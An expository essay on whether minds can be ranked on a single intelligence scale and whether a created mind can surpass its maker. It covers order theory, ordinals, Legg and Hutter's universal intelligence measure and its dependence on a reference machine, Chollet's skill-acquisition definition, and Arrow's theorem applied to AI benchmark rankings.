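# Whether intelligence is a single ordering, and what follows when minds create other minds

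## Ranking minds and creating minds: the basic ideas

Up-creation is the making of a thing that exceeds its maker. The word comes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who gives two examples in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, a post on his blog, The Technium. The first is evolution, which he calls a very dumb process, but which produced human minds. The second is chess programs. A program that beats the world champion has to play better than its own programmers, who are not chess masters, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. These examples are puzzling because most things that people make lack their makers' powers. Puppets do not breathe and statues do not reproduce, so it seems natural to infer that a mind could only produce a lesser mind.

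The question is older than Kelly's name for it. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby (1956) observed that people had for a century commanded far more physical power than their own muscles could supply, and asked whether machines might outdo their brains in the same way. He thought that work on building them could start at once. In *The general and logical theory of automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann held that very simple automata can build only automata less complicated than themselves, while above a certain minimum level an automaton can copy itself or even construct "higher entities". He presented this as a crude step towards a rigorous concept of complication, without which "higher" has no fixed meaning.

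Kelly's chess example bears more directly than his natural selection example on whether one mind can design a better one. Natural selection is not a mind, so it shows only that intelligence can come from something without intelligence. Chess programs are made by minds, and the result is clear because the game itself ranks the players, though most of what a mind does is not ranked this way. Kelly discounted the Deep Blue match, arguing that Kasparov had been rattled by a move he took for a human's. That doubt is harder to sustain now that AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* can use chess as its example of a narrow domain in which AI systems are much more capable than people.

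Two questions remain. The first is whether a single scale of intelligence can rank all minds, and the second is what happens to rank when one mind builds another. The second depends on the first, because calling a creation "smarter than its maker" compares two minds. If that comparison has no answer, there is no fact about whether the creation surpassed its maker.

### Total and partial orders

A total order is a ranking in which any two items can be compared. If different items may also tie, the ranking is called a total preorder. A partial order leaves some pairs incomparable. In all three, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

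Suppose three agents are marked out of ten at chess and translation. Agent A scores 8 at chess and 6 at translation, B scores 5 and 4, and C scores 3 and 9. A dominates B, which means that A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. C beats both of the others at translation but loses to both at chess, so it can't be ranked above or below either of them by dominance, which is therefore only a partial order. If B built A, then B built something that scores better than itself, however the two tasks are weighted. If A built C, we can't tell from the scores alone whether C surpasses A.

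Adding up the marks gives a total order: A has 14, C has 12 and B has 9. If translation counts double, the totals become 21 for C, 20 for A and 13 for B. A stays above B under any positive weights, but the order of A and C depends on the weights. Weights of 3 for chess and 5 for translation produce a tie between A and C, at 54 each. A tie differs from incomparability, because one more mark for C at translation would break the tie in C's favour but leave A and C incomparable under dominance.

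Samuel Alexander, a research analyst at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, proposes an intelligence score for idealized agents that only list theorems in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). He concedes that true intelligence is probably not a total ordering, and compares his score to IQ, which psychologists still study even though one person may be cleverer in some ways and another in others.

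### Smarter, much smarter, twice as smart

Even a total order may carry little information. Finishing places in a race give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Differences between Celsius temperatures are meaningful, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Length has a true zero, so one rod can be twice as long as another.

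Saying that one system is smarter than another requires only a ranking. Saying that it is much smarter, if that means a gap of at least a certain size, requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, and saying that it is twice as smart requires one on which ratios are meaningful. These stronger claims can change when the scale does. For example, if three systems score 10, 100 and 1,000, replacing each score with its base-ten logarithm gives 1, 2 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps, which were 90 and 900, are now equal, and the top system's score drops from ten times the middle one's to one and a half times.

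The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for runaway growth in *The Singularity* (2010) depends on how intelligence is measured. He counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another when the difference is at least δ, the gap between the first machine to exceed every human and that machine's own creator. He also considers making δ a ratio. He acknowledges that any measure on which his argument succeeds will almost certainly have a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. This may not rule out much, since it is doubtful that anyone has intuitions about whether two gaps far above the human range are equal.

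*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) gives "much smarter" a meaning in a more modest way, by treating "significantly less than" as a relation in its own right, which need not come from subtracting one number from another. One can then ask, without doing arithmetic on intelligence, how far a series of significant steps leads.

### Well-founded and Archimedean orders

An order is well-founded if no sequence in it descends forever. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are well-founded because a descent that starts at 1,000 must end within 1,000 steps. The positive fractions are not, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … descends forever.

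An order is Archimedean if endless significant steps upward eventually pass every item. The whole numbers are Archimedean if a significant step is one unit. So are the fractions, if a significant step is some fixed amount, such as a tenth. Ten of those steps gain a whole unit, so enough of them pass any target. The amount must be fixed because a sequence with shrinking steps, such as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, can climb forever without reaching 1. Alexander proves that the real numbers, which are all the points on a continuous line, are also Archimedean.

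Ordinals are numbers for positions in an order, and they continue past all the finite numbers. Alexander introduces them through computer programs that print other programs. A program's value is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs it prints. A program that stops without printing anything has the value 0, a program that prints only that program has the value 1, a program that prints only the program of value 1 has the value 2, and so on. A short program can loop for ever, printing the programs of value 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. Its value is ω (omega), the smallest ordinal greater than every finite number. A program that prints only this looping program has the value ω+1, and a program that prints only that one has the value ω+2. Another loop, which prints the programs of value ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, has the value ω·2.

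Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω, for example, lands on a finite number, and only finitely many steps remain from there. Because no ordinal is immediately below ω, that number can be as large as one likes, so the descent can be as long as one likes. The ascending sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on increases by one at each step forever without reaching ω, so the ordinals are not Archimedean.

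| Order | Does every descent stop? | Do endless significant steps upward pass every item? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Positive fractions | No | Yes, if the steps have a fixed size |
| Ordinals | Yes | No |

It is an open question which of these patterns minds follow, if any, and someone who chooses a number system carelessly can assume an answer by accident. Alexander imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last and each deliberately less intelligent than the master. The story is consistent, but real-number scores can't represent it if every significant step must add at least some fixed positive amount, because the sub-agents' scores would eventually pass the master's. Ordinals can represent it, with the sub-agents at 0, 1, 2, … and the master at ω.

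If the scores must be real numbers, the steps between them have to shrink, and Alexander shows that the sub-agents' scores then bunch together until even small measurement errors exceed the differences between them. Running times in computing are arranged much like the agents. They get significantly worse at each step from *n* to *n*² to *n*³ and so on, and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows them all. Alexander claims only that such an arrangement is plausible for minds, which seems right, since the master agent is a thought experiment.

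The choice of scale also affects how well strong minds can be told apart. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), compares a measure of intelligence to a ladder. If many agents reach the top rung, the ladder does not distinguish them, even if one gets there easily and another barely does. An endless ladder is also poor if some agents can climb arbitrarily high. On a good ladder, every agent has a rung it cannot reach. His ordinal ladder meets this condition because no program can print all and only the programs that have ordinal values.

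### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote of a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Good compares machine and human activity by activity, so his definition needs neither a single scale nor a ranking of people. The machine must only surpass every human in each activity, though the word "far" requires some notion of a significant gap within each one. His argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the word "all", since designing machines is one of the activities.

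Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The lower two grades require an order in which every system can be compared with a human benchmark, and AI+ presupposes that there is a most intelligent human. AI++ further requires comparing the sizes of gaps in intelligence, which a ranking alone does not allow. Chalmers starts from a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system, but he acknowledges that this is a simplification and later restates his argument in terms of particular capacities such as programming ability.

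The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His later book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by AISafety.info, has a similar definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This has become the usual sense of the word. Like Good, Bostrom compares field by field, but he allows exceptions. A machine could qualify and still do worse than some people at something, and under dominance it would then be incomparable with those people. Checking "virtually all" also requires deciding where one field ends and the next begins, and which fields are of interest.

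Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he does not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's ranks superintelligences against each other. Two machines could each far surpass every human at everything while one is better at proving theorems and the other at designing chips. If one had built the other, calling both superintelligent would not determine which ranks higher, or whether either does.

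### Siblings and descendants

A mind can build several minds, which are then siblings, like the sub-agents of the master agent. It can also start a chain of creation, in which each agent builds the next. Good described such a chain when he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. Kelly's unbroken line of ancestors, going back to a first cell four billion years ago, is also a chain, but it is produced by reproduction and selection rather than design. Chalmers uses the word "creation" only for a more direct process than these.

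Siblings can improve without end only if their single maker keeps building better agents, and the maker's own rank may limit them all, as it does for the master agent. In a chain that keeps rising, every new agent must be able to build one that ranks above itself, and the rise stops at the first agent that cannot. Kelly supposes that a mind must reach a critical level before it can build a higher-ranked one.

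Sibling creations and chains of creations also differ when every creation ranks below its maker. Suppose that ranks are ordinals. A maker at ω can produce infinitely many siblings, at 0, 1, 2 and so on, but a chain from the same maker must end. If the first creation is at 1,000, at most 1,000 further generations can follow it. The chain must end because the ordinals are well-founded, which means that they contain no infinite descending sequence. Positive fractions are not well-founded, so on that scale each creation could rank below its maker and the chain could still go on forever.

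Alexander proves, for his own measure of intelligence, that a truthful maker outranks a truthful creation if it knows both the creation's code and its truthfulness. He concludes that no chain of such makers is endless, and compares this with a principle from Darwin's biology that no line of organisms continues forever through single parents alone. The proof does not cover two makers who build a mind together while each keeps part of the code from the other. A lone maker at ω could start infinitely many chains, one through each of its creations, with no upper limit on their lengths, but each chain would still end.

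## Measuring intelligence by performance over all possible tasks

Agent A was better at chess and agent C at translation, so their order depended on how much each task counted. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid both choices. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every task that a computer program could set and gives more weight to tasks with shorter programs. It assigns each agent one number. If that number measures intelligence, all minds fall into a single order, apart from ties.

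### How universal intelligence works

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole world. In each cycle, the environment produces an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, then the agent responds with an action. Formally, the agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

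The reward replaces a stated goal. A trainer cannot explain a goal to a dog but can reward it for the right behaviour, and the same method works for a program that has no language.

Comparing agents also requires a way to add up rewards over time. In Legg and Hutter's example, one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off time by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is its expected total reward there. Whether early or late rewards matter more then depends on the environment.

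There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter take their weights from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests already depend on it. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. For an agent to gain on average from preferring simple hypotheses, simple environments must count for more. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity, K, as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

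Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment may still behave randomly, as a coin does, provided that a program can calculate the probabilities. To critics who think that the real universe may not be computable, Legg and Hutter reply that no known physical law lies outside this class.

Suppose that agents P and Q face three environments. In the first, the same button always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is a maze. The program lengths used here are much shorter than real ones, to keep the arithmetic short.

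| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Value for P | Value for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

P scores 0.225 + 0.050 + 0.006, or about 0.281. Q scores 0.125 + 0.075 + 0.025, or 0.225. If the two agents tie everywhere else, P ranks higher. Q does better in two of the three environments, but the first environment counts eight times as much as the maze.

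Legg and Hutter rank several agents by reasoning about the formula, without computing any scores. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. A simple learner ranks higher if it records the average reward after each pairing of an observation and an action, and usually picks the action with the best record. This learner also outranks Deep Blue, which plays chess very well but fails in very simple environments that carry more weight. A learner that remembers two steps back ranks higher still, because it can discover the alternating buttons. For more complex agents, Legg and Hutter concede that proving which of two ranks higher is usually hard. No program can calculate K for every environment either, so the scores can only be approximate in practice, and two agents may have a definite order that nobody can find out.

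AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Υ uses the same weights, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. AIXI is not computable, so nobody could build it, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. One way is to store AIXI's first moves in an enormous table. This works because rewards after a late enough point contribute almost nothing to the score. So for any computable agent, another computable agent scores higher.

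### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. K is therefore defined relative to a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. On a machine with a built-in instruction for mazes, the same-button game might take 5 bits, the alternating-button game still 3, and the maze 2. P then scores 0.028 + 0.050 + 0.050, about 0.128, and Q scores 0.016 + 0.075 + 0.200, about 0.291. This reverses their ranking, although both agents behave exactly as before.

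By a well-known theorem, switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it can change a weight in Υ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, because the weights are powers of two. In the example, a difference of 3 bits was enough to reverse the order.

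Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), an earlier and shorter statement of the proposal, they expected a switch between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but thought it could matter for agents less complex than the machine itself. In the 2007 paper, they added that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

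Leike and Hutter show that, without a restriction to natural machines, an agent's score can depend almost entirely on its first action. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one particular first action and a reward of 0 forever after any other. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight and all environments share the other 0.1% in the usual way, every environment still has a positive weight. This is therefore a legitimate universal weighting, and some reference machine produces it. Every agent that always makes the same first move now scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. If AIXI, built for the original weights, opens with a losing move, it scores almost nothing.

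Leike and Hutter also keep the measure fixed and change the machine inside AIXI. They pick any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and give AIXI a "dogmatic prior", a weighting under which any departure from the policy very probably leads to a reward of 0 forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above some tiny threshold. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's score on the original measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure uses the dogmatic weights too, AIXI is again the top agent, and because it copies the policy, the policy also scores almost as high as any agent can. Even doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

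One could object that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural and hope their results will help to identify natural ones, but Markus Müller had earlier tried to single out natural machines mathematically and failed. It might help to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the requirement may not exclude much. If the tiny reward in the dogmatic prior is 0.001, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the good one. The number of extra bits the good machine needs to imitate the bad one depends mainly on the complexity of the policy, and doing nothing is a very simple policy.

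The same paper rules out a ranking by dominance alone. If one agent does better than another in some environment, there is a history after which the two act differently. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the second agent's action and 0 forever after any other, so the second agent does better there. Therefore, no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, and if two agents' values differ in some environment, either can be ranked first by choosing suitable weights. This is a serious problem for the idea of a single scale, because the ranking comes entirely from the weights. Combining the environments in a different way would still require a choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), for instance, treats environments as voters on which of two agents is more intelligent, which requires choosing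 the rules of the election.

Experiments can partly show how much this matters for reasonable machines. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested the idea on working programs. They generated environments as random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, so that shorter programs came up more often. They discarded programs that ran too long and tested most of the agents in 10,000 sampled environments. In the longest trials, of 100,000 cycles each, the agents ranked as expected. A random agent came last, four learning programs ranked above it in order of sophistication, and MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, came first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did not come first, apparently because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order.

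The results barely changed when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 2 to 20 or made other small modifications. They find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried, but they still describe the measure's dependence on the machine as perhaps its most worrying problem. The experiment is reassuring about agents whose order specialists would have guessed anyway, but it is weaker evidence about cases like P and Q, where each agent has its own strengths and there is no expected order.

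### Counting all tasks equally

A finite set of tasks can be weighted equally, but this removes the ranking altogether, even though it may seem fairer. Suppose an agent makes two presses, each on a left or right button. Each environment fixes in advance which presses earn a reward of 1 and which earn 0. The reward for the second press may depend on the first, so an environment must specify rewards for two possible first presses and four possible second presses, which gives 2⁶ = 64 environments.

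One agent always presses left. Another presses left first, then presses left again if it got a reward and switches to right if it didn't. For each agent, the first press gives a reward in 32 of the 64 environments. Whatever the result, the second press gives a reward in half of the environments consistent with that result. Both agents get a total reward of 64, an average of 1 per environment, and every other strategy has the same average. Learning is useless here because, across all 64 environments, a button that has given a reward once is no more likely to give one again.

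Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, after a theorem by David Wolpert. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves one for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure, and shows that the original measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have used no-free-lunch theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that these theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. They accept that a more general theorem might limit the intelligence of computable agents, but say they know of none.

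The reply is correct, as the two-button example shows. If we count only the two environments in which the same button always pays, the learner earns 3 in total and the agent that always presses left earns 2. In our world, what worked yesterday often works today, so these environments deserve more weight than ones in which the past is no guide. But this defends a ranking for worlds like ours, and universal intelligence was supposed to cover all computable worlds. Legg and Veness similarly suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge comes up about as often in the test as in reality. Its designers would then have to decide which parts of reality to include and how often each kind of agent meets them.

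### Alternatives: levels of difficulty and efficiency of learning

Even with a sensible machine, Hibbard objects in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, the sum counts performance in easy environments for more than performance in difficult ones. In Legg and Veness's samples, almost 40% of the programs were ten symbols long or shorter, and the shortest did not produce very interesting environments. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, and the two can differ. An environment with intricate observations is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They defend the choice by arguing that Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of hypotheses about the world, not of good strategies.

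Hibbard instead arranges sets of environments in a hierarchy of increasing difficulty. An agent's intelligence is the position of the hardest set it can pass. In a toy version, the same-button game, the alternating buttons and the maze are levels 1, 2 and 3, and the pass mark is 0.5. P passes only level 1 and Q passes all three, so Q ranks higher. P's excellent result in the easiest environment no longer helps it. Agents that pass the same levels tie, even if one scores much higher than another.

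The hierarchy still requires other choices. In the toy version, raising the pass mark to 0.6 makes Q fail at level 1 and puts P ahead. In Hibbard's own proposal, agents play a sequence-prediction game against an opponent that tries to be unpredictable. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates two ideas in this proposal. The first is to measure an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow, in the sense in which 2ⁿ outgrows n². The second is a particular way of assigning numbers to growth rates, which the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary" before surveying several others. Hibbard's measure therefore requires a rule for grading opponents, although it needs no weights. Hibbard (2011) also gives a version for finite machines that takes into account how many steps an agent needs to pass.

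Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe a practical test with a similar aim. The test begins with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity and speed to the subject's performance. The score reflects how far the subject gets rather than an average over all environments. Researchers gave a prototype without the adaptive part to people and to standard learning programs, and the people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, but one could also conclude that it did. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether humans have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from the human senses. Anyone who blames the test relies on a prior judgement about who should rank higher,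 much as Chalmers did when he accepted only measures that fit intuition.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all, whether by a sum or by levels. A system can become skilled at a task because its designers built in the solution or because it had vast amounts of practice, and Chollet doesn't regard either as intelligence. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each task, an agent's score rises with how far the task goes beyond what its training covered. The score falls with the relevant knowledge the agent started with (its priors) and the information it received while learning (its experience). Chollet then averages these scores over a chosen range of tasks.

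Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after a million practice games and the other after a thousand. If testing starts after the practice, both have the same value in the chess environment, so chess contributes no difference between their universal intelligence scores. Chollet's measure ranks the second program higher.

Legg and Hutter had already argued against putting efficiency into the definition, though they were discussing computing resources more than practice. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they write, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. If such a machine really succeeded in a huge range of environments,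 they would not care how it did so. Universal intelligence gives some credit for fast learning, because an agent loses rewards while it is still learning, but it takes no account of what happened before the test began.

Chollet's definition is closer to the common idea that a quick learner is cleverer than a slow one who has practised more. But it requires more choices than universal intelligence does. Someone has to choose the range of tasks, the value of each one and the level of skill that counts as success. Chollet explicitly chooses a human range of tasks and holds that a fair comparison requires agents with similar priors. He also measures priors, experience and difficulty by lengths of programs, so his definition, like universal intelligence, depends on the choice of reference machine.

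The two definitions can disagree about whether a creation has surpassed its maker. Suppose an agent spends years learning a set of games, then builds a program that contains everything it learned. The program plays better than its maker did at the start, and perhaps better than its maker does now. Each game the program plays well adds to its universal intelligence score. Chollet's measure counts the inherited knowledge as priors, so the program could beat its maker at all of these games and still rank lower.

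## When each of two minds is better at something

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He compares the usual picture, with animals, people and future machines on successive rungs, to the old ladder of evolution. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people and there is no such ladder. Kelly thinks the same is true of minds, and says we have no evidence for any correct order of intelligence among a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel, he writes, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person.

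Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be the best in every dimension, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialists. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. He expects the same of artificial minds: "no one entity will do all we do better".

The comparison with evolution is weak. All living species may be equally evolved, but we can still rank them by weight, and we can't learn from the family tree whether intelligence can be ranked the same way. The argument from trade-offs is better, but it applies only to designs with the same resources. A new computer can have a faster processor, more memory and more storage than an old one. A large mind might likewise beat a small one at everything, even if it lost to specialists of its own size. Kelly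 accepts that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further than Kelly by defining intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks that an agent has only together with its context, which includes its surroundings, its tools and other agents. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but not alone. Likewise, an agent's performance generally changes when its context does. They conclude that comparing agents from different niches is difficult and may be incoherent.

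However, the context can be made part of the task. Finding acorns in a wood and finding keys in a flat are different tasks, and one could score both a squirrel and a person on each. Their argument adds many tasks on which to compare agents, but it doesn't rule out comparing them on each one.

### Dominance and weights

One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks. It also can't form a cycle, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A does at least as well as C on every task and better than C wherever it beats B, so A dominates C. But dominance leaves some pairs unranked. If A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, while B scores 60 in mathematics and 65 in writing, neither dominates the other.

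Incomparable pairs become more common as we add tasks. Two agents are incomparable once each has beaten the other at some task, and adding more tasks can't change that. If one agent has won every task so far, a single loss on a new task makes the pair incomparable. If each result were an independent fair coin toss with no ties, the probability that one of the two agents wins all *n* tasks would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 1/2 for two tasks but only 1/512 for ten, so on average 511 out of 512 pairs would be incomparable after ten tasks.

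An agent that is good at one task is often good at others, so real results are not independent. But even if a much stronger agent wins each task independently with probability 0.9, it wins all of ten tasks only about 35% of the time, and all of fifty about 0.5%. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments.

We have to weight the tasks to rank A and B. With equal weights, A averages 65 and B averages 62.5. With a weight of 0.4 for mathematics and 0.6 for writing, B leads, because A scores 36 + 24 = 60 and B scores 24 + 39 = 63. The two tie when mathematics has a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45, so anyone who calls A smarter is implicitly giving mathematics more weight than that.

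Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the scale used for each score. If the examiners had marked writing out of 150 instead of 100, A's total would be 90 + 60 = 150 and B's would be 60 + 97.5 = 157.5. B would lead, although neither agent had changed. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, often have this problem. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) objects that averaging scores across tasks assumes that they all measure the same kind of quantity, and proposes ranking systems by voting rules instead.

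### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Voting avoids the problem of units because each benchmark contributes only an order. Suppose that three models have the following scores.

| Benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Writing | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Coding | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Model A beats model B on mathematics and coding, B beats model C on mathematics and writing, and C beats A on writing and coding. Each model beats another on two of the three benchmarks, so comparing them by majority produces a cycle. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) points out that "longer more often than" need not be a transitive relation between sticks, even though "longer than" is.

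Another rule gives a model 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. This never produces a cycle, but it has a different fault. Suppose three benchmarks rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. If we remove C and give one point for each win, A beats B by 3 to 2. So the order of A and B depends on whether C, which scores far lower than both, is included.

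The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has some fault of this kind. Suppose a rule turns any rankings of at least three models, by finitely many benchmarks, into one overall ranking. We might want it to satisfy unanimity and independence. Unanimity means that if every benchmark ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too. Independence means that the overall order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two. By Arrow's theorem, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which a single benchmark settles the result however the others rank the models.

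The table helps to explain why. A set of benchmarks is a winning bloc if the overall ranking must put one model above another whenever every benchmark in the set does. Suppose that mathematics and coding form a winning bloc, and that mathematics and writing form another. Mathematics and coding both put A above B, and mathematics and writing both put B above C, so A must rank above C overall. But only mathematics puts A above C. By independence, B's scores can't affect how A and C are ranked, so mathematics alone is enough to put A above C, even when coding and writing both put C above A. A longer argument extends this to every pair of models.

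The overlap of any two winning blocs is also a winning bloc. Arrow's conditions also imply that if we divide the benchmarks into two groups, one of the groups is a winning bloc. So with three benchmarks, if no single benchmark were a winning bloc, every pair would be. But any two of these pairs overlap in a single benchmark, which would then be a winning bloc, a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that with any finite number of benchmarks, one of them is a dictator.

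The theorem doesn't apply to an average, because an average uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order, but this brings back the problem of units. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) explores another way around the theorem by testing whether real benchmarks ever produce the rankings that cause trouble. If the models can be arranged along a line so that, on every benchmark, scores fall in either direction from the top model, then majority voting produces no cycles, provided the number of benchmarks is odd and there are no ties. No such line exists for the three models in the table above, because the middle model could never come last, and each of the three comes last on some benchmark.

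*Beyond Arrow* looks for such lines in three metrics' rankings of models on each subject of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Where a line exists, a majority vote among the metrics ranks those models consistently, but adding a model or metric could break the pattern.

### An election with infinitely many voters

With infinitely many voters, we can keep dividing them without ever reaching a single one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* uses this to rank agents without a dictator. The voters are an infinite list of environments, and each votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward there, or for a tie. The size of the lead doesn't count, because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that every reward is 10,000 times as large.

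An ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are winning blocs, subject to four conditions. The empty set is not a winning bloc. Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc. The overlap of two winning blocs is a winning bloc. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all other environments is a winning bloc. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more reward form a winning bloc.

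This always gives a consistent ranking. In each environment, A does better, B does better or they tie, and exactly one of these three sets of environments is a winning bloc. Suppose that A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Then the environments where A beats B form a winning bloc, as do those where B beats C. The overlap of these two blocs is therefore also a winning bloc, and A beats C in every environment in it, so A ranks above C.

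To avoid a dictator, we can rule that every finite set of environments loses. Every set that leaves out only finitely many environments then wins. The overlap of two such sets also leaves out only finitely many, so it wins too. Either the even-numbered environments or the odd-numbered ones must also win, but neither this rule nor the four conditions determine which. There are infinitely many such choices, and they must all be consistent with one another. Mathematicians have proved that a complete set of choices exists, but also that it is impossible, in a precise sense, to exhibit one. Any given ultrafilter of this kind puts A and B in a definite order, but nobody can write the ultrafilter down to work out what that order is.

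Some results don't depend on these choices. If A earns more than B in all but finitely many environments, A ranks higher under every ultrafilter without a dictator. But if each earns more than the other in infinitely many environments, A ranks higher under some ultrafilters and B under others. So the rankings agree only on pairs where one agent nearly dominates the other. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different electorates might measure different types of intelligence.

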